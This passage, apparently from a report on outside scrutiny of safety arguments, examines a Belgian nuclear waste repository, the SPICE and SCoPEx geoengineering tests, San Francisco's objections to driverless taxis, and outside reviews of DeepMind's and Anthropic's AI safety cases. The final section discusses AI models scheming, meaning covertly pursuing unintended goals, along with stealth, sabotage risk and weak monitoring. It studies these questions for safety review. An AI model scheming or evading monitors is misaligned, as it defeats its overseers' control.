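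Dessel also had reason to take part because it already housed the waste in a temporary store, and many residents feared that the waste would stay there if no other municipality took it. The council could refuse the repository, but refusing would not have removed the waste, so its choice was less free than its formal right to refuse suggests. This also gave residents a reason to care about the quality of the design, whatever they received in return. The benefits may help to explain why Dessel accepted the repository, but not why STOLA wanted a basement under it.

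### Who had the knowledge, and who had a voice

Bergmans reports that local members were troubled most by their dependence on the waste agency for information. They had money for independent advice but struggled to find Dutch-speaking experts outside the nuclear industry. People funded to challenge AI safety cases could also have trouble finding experts outside the AI industry. Hooft and colleagues warned that having too many nuclear workers in a working group could make the discussion so technical that other members would drop out.

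The partnerships questioned the waste agency's engineers closely and opposed the agency in public when they thought it was acting against local interests. But Bergmans acknowledges that they never rejected its basic proposals. The favourable international review suggests that those proposals were broadly sound, although FANC's 300 questions suggest that better-equipped critics could still find many issues.

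People outside the host municipalities had much less say. Regional authorities could only advise, and people elsewhere in Belgium or across the nearby Dutch border had no seats. The university researchers had recommended this to make it easy for local people to take part and to keep wider interests from dominating. Yet even in Dessel and Mol, few residents other than students working on school assignments visited the partnerships' offices. Bergmans takes the lack of public outcry as a sign that the partnerships represented their communities, but people may also have been paying little attention.

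Taking part in a partnership did not guarantee Mol a say in the final choice. The waste agency had always said it would not choose between Mol and Dessel. When the government demanded a preference, the agency's director-general recommended Dessel in a confidential note without consulting either partnership. Many people in Mol felt betrayed, more by the secrecy than by the result. The municipalities, partnerships and waste agency did not sign a new agreement to work together until November 2007.

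The partnerships also could not reopen the decision to build a repository somewhere. Slides published by the European Nuclear Society (2006) sum up the government's 1998 position as "disposal is the choice". A municipality could refuse to host the repository, but the government had already rejected longer temporary storage. Bergmans argues that the right to refuse still mattered. Because joining a partnership did not commit a municipality to hosting, local anti-nuclear activists and environmental groups were willing to help with the design.

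Much of this evidence comes from people involved in the process. Bergmans worked at the University of Antwerp, which had helped design the partnerships. Bergmans had also written the 2002 paper with staff from the waste agency and both partnerships. The later account reports the complaints about information and the anger in Mol, so it is not simply promotional.

### How much the partnerships changed

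The design was still open when the partnerships started work, since the waste agency had neither a site nor a detailed plan. There is also good evidence that the agency had not planned the basement residents wanted, because it had proposed a raised building. The evidence does not show what the agency had planned for the roof or the waste packages before the partnerships made their requests.

Public influence is better documented here than in the American reactor hearings. The waste agency named the partnerships' requirements in its own safety report, and the international reviewers understood that the inspection rooms and gallery came largely from the partnerships.

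Some of these features might have appeared anyway. The design resembles repositories already operating in France and Spain, and the waste agency's engineers could have borrowed the roof or the concrete packages from elsewhere. They would probably also have included some way to detect leaks. But the reviewers asked for a fuller justification of the inspection rooms, which suggests that specialists did not think the rooms were obviously necessary. Without STOLA, the repository might well have had drains but no inspection space beneath the waste.

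## Public dialogue as a condition for geoengineering experiments

The Belgian waste agency needed a municipality's consent before it could build. In 2011 British research funders set a milder condition for an experiment in geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the planet's environment on a large scale to counteract climate change. They would pay for the experiment only if the researchers satisfied a panel on several points, including how they would find out what the public thought. The researchers never carried out the experiment. A similar project at Harvard ended in 2024 without any field tests, three years after representatives of the Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, objected to its first planned flight.

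### What the researchers wanted to test

Both projects studied the idea of cooling the Earth by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about 0.5°C for about two years, according to *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013).

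Deliberately reflecting sunlight to cool the planet could change the weather in countries that had never agreed to it. It would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. If people stopped suddenly while carbon dioxide levels were still high, temperatures would rise fast.

The British project was called SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering. Its engineers were studying whether a giant helium balloon could hold up a 20-kilometre hose that pumped particles into the stratosphere. They did most of the work on computers and in laboratories, but they also wanted to fly a smaller balloon with a one-kilometre hose over a disused airfield in Norfolk and spray 150 litres of water, about two bathfuls. They would watch how the wind moved the balloon and hose, and use the data to improve their computer models.

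The Harvard project, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), would eventually have released reflective particles. Frank Keutsch and David Keith planned to send a balloon about 20 kilometres up, release a small amount of calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, and measure how the particles behaved. Keutsch compared the release to less than a minute of flight by a Boeing 747.

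Neither test was big enough to affect the climate. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, wrote in *Testbed news* (2012), on his blog The Reluctant Geoengineer, that he found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment".

### The stage gate

On the advice of the scientists who had reviewed the proposal, SPICE's main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), withheld the money for the balloon test and set up a stage gate, which a project may pass only by meeting stated conditions. A panel would examine the team's evidence and recommend whether to release the money. Slides published by the National Academies list the panel's members as an aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, someone from civil society and two social scientists.

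EPSRC also asked researchers at Cardiff University to find out what members of the public thought. *Public Engagement on Geoengineering Research* (Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011) describes the workshops they held. A recruitment agency found 32 people in Cardiff, Norwich and Nottingham, telling them only that they would discuss society's responses to climate change. Each group met for a day and a half. On the first day, participants learned about climate change and several kinds of geoengineering. That night they described geoengineering to a friend or relative and wrote down the reaction. On the second day, the organisers introduced the SPICE test, and the experts left the room while participants worked out what to ask. The group then questioned Kirsty Kuo, one of the project's engineers.

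Almost all participants were willing to let the test go ahead, but very few were comfortable with the idea of putting particles in the stratosphere. Participants wanted the test to be safe and the researchers to be open with people living nearby. They also thought funders should give ethics and governance as much weight as engineering, and that governments should already be working on international rules. One participant asked why anyone would test a way to deliver the particles before finding out what the particles would do. Others did not want to make the decision. A woman in Cardiff imagined an accident after the public had voted in favour, and said, "I don't wanna be to blame if it goes wrong."

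The panel had the workshop findings when it met in June 2011. *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013) explains how the panel used them.

| What the SPICE team had to show | Where things stood after the panel met |
|---|---|
| The test was safe | The team had dealt with this in a risk assessment |
| The test complied with regulations | The panel asked for nothing more |
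| The team would explain the project clearly to those concerned | The panel wanted a plan for communicating with people near the site that took account of the workshops |
| The team had described possible future uses and effects, and would keep them under review | The panel wanted a regularly updated document on risks, ethics and social questions |
| The team had ways to learn the views of the public and of interested groups | The workshops satisfied the first half; the panel told the team to consult campaigners, scientists and other interested groups |

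The workshops therefore influenced what the researchers had to do next. The participants had mostly accepted the test, so the workshops gave the panel no reason to stop it. But 32 people who had barely heard of geoengineering could not represent its organised opponents, whom the researchers had not yet consulted.

### Why the SPICE balloon never flew

At the British Science Festival on 14 September 2011, the team announced the date and place of the test. On 29 September EPSRC postponed it for six months to allow more discussion with interested groups, and the same day campaigners handed in a petition against it from more than 50 organisations. ETC Group's *Open letter about SPICE geoengineering test* (2011) had asked the government and the research councils to suspend the project. The campaigners feared that it would distract politicians from cutting emissions and lead other countries to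 conclude that Britain was not negotiating in good faith.

Mail & Guardian's *Scientists criticise geo-engineering projects* (2011) gives both sides' explanations for the delay. Mike Childs of Friends of the Earth thought the outcry must have made the funders "sit back and think". Watson replied that they had decided before the most committed environmental groups got involved. In The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed delay* (2011), written the day after the announcement, he had attributed the decision to the panel and said his team supported the delay.

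Most of the evidence supports Watson's account. The panel had asked for these consultations in June, three months before the petition. Geoengineering Politics' *UK Government Rejects Call to Suspend SPICE* (2011) reports that the energy ministry later turned down the campaigners' request and told them that such decisions belonged to the research councils. But the campaigners had also written to the research councils, and the ministry's reply can't show how EPSRC reacted. It is also odd that the team publicised a date in September for a test that had not passed the gate. Watson later said the team had needed clearer signals that the gate was likely to be imposed. The protests may have made EPSRC less willing to overlook the matter.

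The team cancelled the test in May 2012. Watson said this was because no international rules existed for such experiments, there was a dispute about a patent application, and resolving both would take so long that the results would no longer be much use to the project.

Cressey reports in *Canceled* that Peter Davidson, a consultant, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, had applied for a patent on equipment for spreading particles from a balloon before anyone proposed the project. Davidson had been a mentor at the workshop that produced SPICE, though he said he had stayed out of discussions of the project there. He insisted that he had told EPSRC about the pending patent, but many of the team learned the details only a year into the project. Nobody suggested that the two men had acted improperly, and Hunt said any income would go to climate charities. Still, the patent made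 it harder to believe the team's promise not to profit from its results.

People close to the project disagreed about which reason mattered most. Pidgeon and colleagues say it was the patent. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Hunt said that EPSRC had never given permission and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". Peter Cox, who had directed the original workshop, thought failing to clear the gate was reason enough to postpone.

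These explanations are compatible, because the gate delayed the test long enough for other problems to end it. Without the delay, the team would probably have flown the balloon in October 2011, months before the patent dispute became public.

Judged by the four questions, the stage gate clearly affected a technical decision. EPSRC had not released the money, the team wanted to fly in October, and its leader attributed the delay to the panel. The evidence that members of the public caused the delay is much weaker. The workshop participants did not ask for one, and the panel's demands had already made one likely when the campaigners asked for it. If the campaigners had an effect, they probably made EPSRC enforce its own conditions.

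### The Saami Council and the Harvard flight

In 2019, Harvard set up an outside committee to advise the university and the SCoPEx researchers on whether the experiment should go ahead and on what conditions. The committee was to consider the experiment's scientific value, its risks and the need to involve other people. Harvard chose the members, and the committee could not forbid the experiment.

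The researchers planned a first flight for June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, with the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation. They would test the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. They asked the committee to review the plan.

In February the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in four countries, joined Swedish environmental groups in writing to the committee. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* demanded that the researchers cancel the flight because the technology they wanted to develop could have catastrophic consequences. The Council's later *Petition* objected to putting humans in control of the whole Earth, even the atmosphere. Geoengineering Monitor's *Letter to the Swedish Government on Planned SCoPEx Test Flight* accepted that the first flight, planned for June, would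 test only equipment, but pointed out that its stated purpose was to prepare for a later release of particles.

The committee advised the researchers to suspend flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on thorough public engagement there, including with Indigenous people. The Keutsch Group confirmed on its website that the researchers had agreed. At the end of March, the Swedish Space Corporation announced that it and Harvard had decided together not to carry out the flight that year.

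This is better evidence of public influence than anything in the SPICE case. The flight was still under review, and the Saami Council wanted the opposite of what the researchers intended. The decision came about a month after the letter, and the researchers said in their statement that engagement with Indigenous people was a condition for flying. The committee might have asked for local consultation anyway, since that was part of its job. But the researchers had already chosen a site and a month without it, so the letter probably influenced the decision. The council had asked for cancellation, but the committee recommended only a suspension.

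Who ended the project is less clear. In late 2023 the researchers told the committee they intended to suspend SCoPEx, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that Keutsch was no longer pursuing it. The committee never had to rule on the release of particles. ETC Group (2024) called the outcome a victory for civil society and Indigenous organisations, and Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, also attributes the lack of field tests to these groups' opposition. A former chair of the committee wrote in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) that the research team decided to cancel. Years of opposition could easily have discouraged the researchers, but they might have moved on for other reasons.

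### Whether safety was the right question

While the SPICE test was on hold, researchers interviewed 29 people, including 12 from environmental and humanitarian groups and 11 scientists, and held a workshop with 15 people. Stilgoe and colleagues, two of whom worked on SPICE, report a surprising degree of agreement that the test posed no direct environmental risk but still deserved more debate. One interviewee said, "The purpose was the problem." Others feared that each experiment would bring actual use of geoengineering closer. The researchers had picked people likely to be critical but constructive, so the interviews do not show how common these views were.

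The National Academies slides describe the same event both as a balloon spraying water and as Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. A risk assessment can settle whether spraying the water is dangerous, but it does little to address objections to a climate-engineering trial. In safety-case terms, the critics had no defeater for the claim that the test was safe. They accepted that claim but thought the researchers had answered the wrong question. The workshop participants saw the event in both ways, which is how they could approve of the test while disliking the technology.

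Edward Parson and SCoPEx co-founder David Keith proposed thresholds to keep the two questions separate. Governments would ban experiments large enough to have a detectable effect on the environment, and scientists could run very small ones freely. This would give researchers clear rules and stop a dispute about the distant future from blocking a harmless test. Stilgoe and colleagues reply that people will disagree about where to put the thresholds, and that scientific limits will not win public trust by themselves. The same objection applies to release thresholds for AI models.

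But researchers can get around a rule based on purpose by describing their purpose differently. At about the same time as SPICE, the E-PEACE project ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation that was clearly relevant to geoengineering. Its researchers did not describe it as geoengineering research, and it avoided some of the attention that SPICE attracted. Requiring public dialogue only for projects described as geoengineering gives researchers a reason to avoid that description.

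### Do such gates block useful knowledge?

Hunt thought that geoengineering would be cheap enough for some country to try it eventually, with or without international agreement. He wanted to do the research beforehand, not in a crisis. Opponents had pointed to how much was unknown, but that was why he and his colleagues wanted to run the test. John Shepherd, who had chaired a Royal Society study of geoengineering, doubted that the balloon would work but was sorry not to find out. A failed test might have helped the opponents by ruling out one way to deliver the particles.

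In ARIA's *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators* (2025), the oversight committee for a British government research programme argued that any decision to develop, use or ban climate cooling methods should draw on as much information as possible.

Critics reply that research does more than supply information. The philosopher Dale Jamieson warned in 1996 that research often leads to development without anyone first deciding whether to develop the technology. Money, careers and patents can build up around one option and make it harder to abandon. The SPICE patent application gave people a concrete reason to worry about this, although it does not show that the test would have led to deployment.

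SPICE lost little knowledge because of the gate. Hunt said almost all of the project was going ahead as normal, and his group studied the effect of wind on kite strings instead. Shepherd called the balloon an optional extra. SCoPEx probably lost more, because its purpose was to measure particles in the stratosphere, and volcanic eruptions are an imperfect guide to how deliberately released particles would behave. Whether the delay was worth it depends largely on how likely a small test is to lead to large-scale use, and neither side had good evidence about that.

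Much of the frustration came from bad timing. Phil Macnaghten, who chaired the SPICE panel, and Richard Owen, who designed the process, wrote in *Nature* that the framework should have existed before the project, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria. Watson quoted them in *Good governance for geoengineering* (The Reluctant Geoengineer, 2011) and mostly agreed. The SCoPEx committee's final report similarly recommended involving people as early as possible and not assuming what would worry them, according to Scientific American. Jinnah, Talati and colleagues, all members of the committee, add in *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?* (2024) that setting standard or central rules in advance could reduce the tensions they had experienced.

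Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which also helped fund SPICE, has since commissioned another public dialogue on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth. In its report on the dialogue, NERC (2026) says it will work with the researchers it funds, the government and ARIA to develop a framework for this research.

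## San Francisco's objections to driverless taxis

San Francisco's agencies could cite what driverless taxis had already done on the city's streets, whereas critics of geoengineering were objecting to experiments that had not happened yet. In 2023 the agencies used reports from firefighters, other city workers and 911 callers to oppose requests by Cruise and Waymo to expand their driverless taxi services. California approved the expansion anyway. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and the state suspended the company's permits.

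### Who decided and who could object

General Motors owned most of Cruise, and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Each company needed two permits from the state. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a car could safely drive itself on public roads, and in which places and conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, decided whether the company could carry passengers and charge them. CPUC (2023) sets out what each company could already do:

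| Service in San Francisco | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Free rides with no driver | Whole city, at any time | Whole city, at any time |
| Paid rides with no driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed |
| Request in December 2022 | Paid rides with no driver across the city, at any time | The same |

A refusal would therefore not have taken the cars off the streets, but without fares the companies would have had less reason to run many of them.

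Anyone could file a protest or a response within 20 days of an application, and the commission gave the city several extra weeks. But a protest could not reopen an earlier commission order or rest only on policy objections. According to CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), Cruise's application drew one protest, from three San Francisco agencies. Los Angeles's transport department and a public transport association also expressed concern. Thirty-nine people and organisations wrote in support, including groups representing blind and disabled people, who hoped the cars would make it easier to get around.

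The city had advantages that most public challengers lack, including lawyers, analysts and access to emergency records. It wanted the commission to restrict paid driverless service rather than ban it, by keeping the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, letting the fleets grow only in stages, and publishing performance data before each expansion.

### What each side counted

Cruise claimed that its cars would drive more safely than people, but it did not have to prove this to get the commission's permit. Each company submitted a plan for protecting passengers, for example by responding to emergencies and helping people find the right car. The commission's staff checked that the plan covered the required topics and that its methods were reasonable. The rules set no minimum standard for how well the cars had driven.

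The commission nevertheless said that both companies had good safety records. Since June 2022, Cruise had reported five collisions, none of which caused injuries, under its permit for paid driverless rides. Waymo's cars had not injured anyone in California while driving without a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car ready to take over.

Most of the city's evidence concerned driverless cars stopping in traffic lanes, blocking buses and trams, running over fire hoses and driving into emergency scenes. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023), which the city's transport agency filed jointly with two other local agencies, describes a fire in January at which a firefighter smashed a Cruise car's window to stop it. In March, two Cruise cars drove through tape closing off a street, and one became tangled in fallen power lines. Fire department staff had written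 18 reports of driverless cars interfering with their work, and the department's leaders said there had been other incidents.

The agencies also compiled a monthly count from 911 calls, city employees, members of the public, the press and social media:

| Incidents reported in 2023 | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 5 |
| February | 19 | 10 |
| March | 59 | 34 |
| April | 57 | 30 |

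The number of reported incidents could have risen because the cars were getting worse, because there were more of them, or because more people knew where to complain. The agencies thought they were hearing about only a small minority of incidents. They found that 62% of Cruise's incidents happened between 7 p.m. and midnight, but could not tell whether the cars performed worse in the dark or drove more during those hours.

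To answer these questions, the city needed to know how far the cars had driven, when, and how often they had stopped unexpectedly. The companies did not have to report unplanned stops to the commission. They had also claimed confidentiality for parts of their quarterly reports, so the city saw only redacted versions. Traffic tickets could not provide this information either, because California law gave police no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation. People who challenge the safety claims of frontier AI developers face the same difficulty wherever the developers hold the records of failures and have only limited duties to report them.

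### The dispute over injury rates

The city had some crash data because companies had to report collisions to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between June and November 2022, Cruise reported four injury crashes in about 790,000 miles of driving. That is 506 per 100 million miles, or 6.3 times the national rate of 80 injuries. The city estimated Waymo's rate at 1.3 times the national average, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2023).

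The commission objected that the sample was tiny and that the city had compared urban streets with the whole country. It also noted that three of the four Cruise crashes had happened with a safety driver in the car, who in one case had already taken over the steering. In three of the four, someone had run into the back of the Cruise car. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) makes similar points about Waymo. The city had apparently relied on two crashes in 1.9 million miles, and in one of them, by Waymo's account, its car had not touched another vehicle.

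The small sample does not fully explain Cruise's high figure. If the four crashes were independent chance events, the usual 95% range for the true rate would run from about 1.7 to 16 times the national rate. A bigger problem is that the national figure comes from crashes reported to the police, but nobody called the police to at least two of the four Cruise crashes. Only one of the four involved a car with no safety driver, which is too few to estimate a rate for driverless cars.

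The city reasonably replied that the companies had written the public descriptions of the rear-end crashes themselves. It also pointed out that NHTSA had noted some of these crashes may have happened because the driverless cars braked suddenly for no reason.

San Francisco also had a good argument that the evidence did not support the commission's own conclusion. If 790,000 miles were too few to establish a bad record, the 87,283 miles in which Cruise had its five collisions were too few to establish a good one. Those miles were at most a tenth of Cruise's driving in the period. Cruise had one collision about every 17,500 of those miles, and an average American drives about 13,500 miles a year. This does not prove that Cruise drove badly, because many small collisions between human drivers go unreported.

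### The August vote

On 10 August 2023 the commission approved both applications by three votes to one, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) reports. The commission set no limits on hours, areas or numbers of cars.

The commission agreed that the incidents were hazardous. But its staff had decided that the city's protest lacked proper grounds, because it raised policy objections and questions the commission had settled in 2020, so they treated it as an ordinary response. The commission answered the city's arguments in some detail, but judged the applications by the 2020 rules, which the companies had met. It left the cars' technical safety to the DMV and said new requirements belonged in a separate rulemaking. It called the reported incidents "anecdotes" and invited the city to help design better data collection.

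This approach is defensible because companies need to know which rules they must meet, and the commission could still suspend a permit later. The city replied that the commission had its own legal duty to protect public safety, and that it could restrict the cars to a smaller area than the maximum the DMV had approved. The city also thought the data should be collected before the expansion, not after.

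In a safety case, the developer has to show that its system is safe. Here the companies had only to submit a complete and reasonable plan, while the city had to show that the cars were dangerous, using data that the companies largely controlled. Commissioner John Reynolds acknowledged on the day of the vote that "we do not yet have the data" to compare the cars with human drivers.

### The October collision and what Cruise disclosed

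On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a downtown street against the light, then fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the commission. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident. Staff planned to show officials a 45-second video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves. Poor internet connections probably kept the DMV and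 NHTSA from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

San Francisco's transport, fire and police officials watched the same video that afternoon without interruption. They asked to see it again and noticed the second movement. When they asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, Cruise confirmed that it had.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two reasons, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied hiding the video. It stopped all driverless operations and, according to NHTSA, recalled 950 vehicles.

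The commission fined Cruise $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, which was the maximum according to Claims Journal (2024). Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's employees had intended to mislead regulators, although it found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging. The firm had not interviewed any of the regulators. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record to influence the crash investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise had lost $611 million in one quarter of 2023, so these payments mattered far less to it than the suspension.

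### Had the city been right?

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, was partly right to say that the DMV's suspension of Cruise's autonomous vehicles "vindicates" the city's safety concerns (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

The city's most detailed warnings were about cars that blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. It had not predicted that a car would hit someone, stop and then move off with the person underneath. The car moved to clear the lane, which the city usually wanted stopped cars to do. The collision fits the city's broader warning that the technology was still under development and handled unusual situations badly, but almost any serious failure would fit that warning too.

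The warning about data was much more accurate. The city had complained that regulators depended on companies' own accounts of crashes, and Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account of its worst crash.

It is also unclear whether the city's proposals would have prevented the collision. The city had asked for limits on paid service downtown, where the woman was hit. But even before the August vote, Cruise was allowed to run free driverless rides there at that hour, and the car had no passenger. A smaller fleet would have made such a collision less likely but not impossible.

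The DMV did not suspend Waymo, and Cruise's conduct is weak evidence about the safety of Waymo's cars. The city had pointed out early in 2023 that most incidents involved Cruise, though it could not tell whether Waymo drove better or just drove less. Much better evidence came in 2025, when Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless operation with human driving in the same cities and found that its cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. Although the researchers worked for the company, they had about thirty times as many miles to study as the city had in 2023. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024.

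Since July 2026, a California law passed in 2024 has allowed police to issue the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. In April 2025 the DMV proposed new rules for testing and operating the cars and took public comments. SFCTA's *San Francisco County Transportation Authority Feedback on Proposed Regulations* (2025) shows that the county was still raising objections that June.

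### How much influence the city had

San Francisco objected before the commission voted, asking for limits that neither company intended to accept. But the 2020 rules left the commission's staff little to decide beyond whether each plan was complete and reasonable. The city got none of the limits it requested. In September it asked the commission to reconsider, and it had received no answer when the DMV suspended Cruise.

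The city had more effect on the regulators' plans for collecting data. In May 2023 the commission began work on new reporting requirements and acknowledged that local transport agencies and emergency services had raised the problems. It also asked for comments on a formal way for cities to share incident reports. This is good evidence that the city helped put the subject on the agenda, but by August 2023 the work was still unfinished and had not restricted any cars.

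The suspension was a technical decision, since it stopped the cars from operating, but the collision and Cruise's conduct are enough to explain it without the city's protest. City officials may still have contributed by telling the DMV about the second movement. The DMV said it had learned of the movement from another government agency, which it did not name. San Francisco's officials had understood the video on the first day, but NHTSA also had a copy by then, so either could have been the source.

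## Outside experts reviewing DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety arguments

San Francisco's agencies had to rely on redacted reports when they argued about driverless taxis, because the companies held most of the data. Experts who review frontier AI have worked with very different amounts of information. Six people examined a Google DeepMind safety case using little more than the published paper. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has read confidential versions of Anthropic's safety arguments. In 2026, its staff began working inside the company.

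### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind did not try to prove that the model had the right goals.

DeepMind based its argument on two claims. The first was that a model could cause severe harm by scheming only if it had both situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the setting it is running in, and the stealth of a highly skilled human. The second was that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. If both claims are true, Gemini could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind supported the first claim with published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second with tests on tasks that stood in for real situations.

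### What the six reviewers did

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a single round of review. Six people with experience in system safety, AI governance and machine learning each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its top claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end.

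Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down concerns, so that nobody's opinion would steer the group too early. The team then examined what the case covered, made its own list of ways the model could cause severe harm, and went through every step looking for defeaters. Finally, it weighed the evidence and wrote counter-cases.

Many of the defeaters concerned vague wording. DeepMind had not said how much harm counted as severe, or whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people might connect to it. The case covered use inside the company, but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant DeepMind's researchers or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when it decided to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it only as research. The case also needed to state what would make it out of date, because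 some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked make a product more useful, and DeepMind was working to improve them.

The reviewers' most concrete objection was a counterexample to DeepMind's claim about stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI model under similar oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike sent out in July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. They cited an estimated loss of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The update had got through the ordinary checks without anyone at CrowdStrike hiding anything.

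The outage was an accident at another company, so it does not show that a scheming model could cause one at Google. But it counts against the general claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers found that DeepMind had supported this claim with little more than an analogy. Their other example was weaker because it fell short of their own definition of severe harm, which started at $1 billion in losses. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after installing faulty code.

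### Why the tests gave only weak support

The reviewers weighed the test results by asking whether they were more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the results moderately supported the narrow claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the broader claim that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use.

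The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour. The stealth tests overlapped, so they provided less evidence than the same number of independent tests would have. DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing as well as it could, and the model might do better with more tools or a longer record of its work. In most of these objections, called undercutting defeaters, the reviewers accepted the scores but questioned what DeepMind inferred from them. They used verbal ratings because any numbers would have been highly subjective, and they found the discussion more useful than the ratings.

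They developed their objections into three counter-cases:

- Tests of a model's behaviour cannot, on their own, establish that a dangerous ability is absent when the stakes are this high.
- DeepMind relied too heavily on human oversight. AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can check, and may all make the same mistake at once. The people checking them get tired and tend to trust the machine.
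- DeepMind's evidence was all about the product. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries also require evidence about how an organisation works.

The reviewers do not report that DeepMind changed anything in response. DeepMind had already decided to release the model by the time the review appeared, having published the model's documentation ten months earlier, in June 2025. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it only as research. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument more clearly than most developers do, and worried that published criticism might discourage companies from releasing safety cases.

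### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR had much more contact with the company it reviewed. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which assess the dangers from its models and how well its safeguards work. In a 2025 pilot report, it argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review were revised several times as a result.

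In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that Anthropic was withholding from the public and gave its opinion on each redaction. Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, three weeks after the original, and METR expected the public version to change to match. The DeepMind reviewers had no exchange of this kind.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, relying partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before automating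 it completely.

METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. METR again expected Anthropic to revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, listed a new threshold for automated AI research among its changes. METR's criticism may have contributed to this change, but the only evidence is that the change came after the criticism.

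METR's next review had more restrictive terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Confidential examples also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

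### How fast AI was speeding up Anthropic's research

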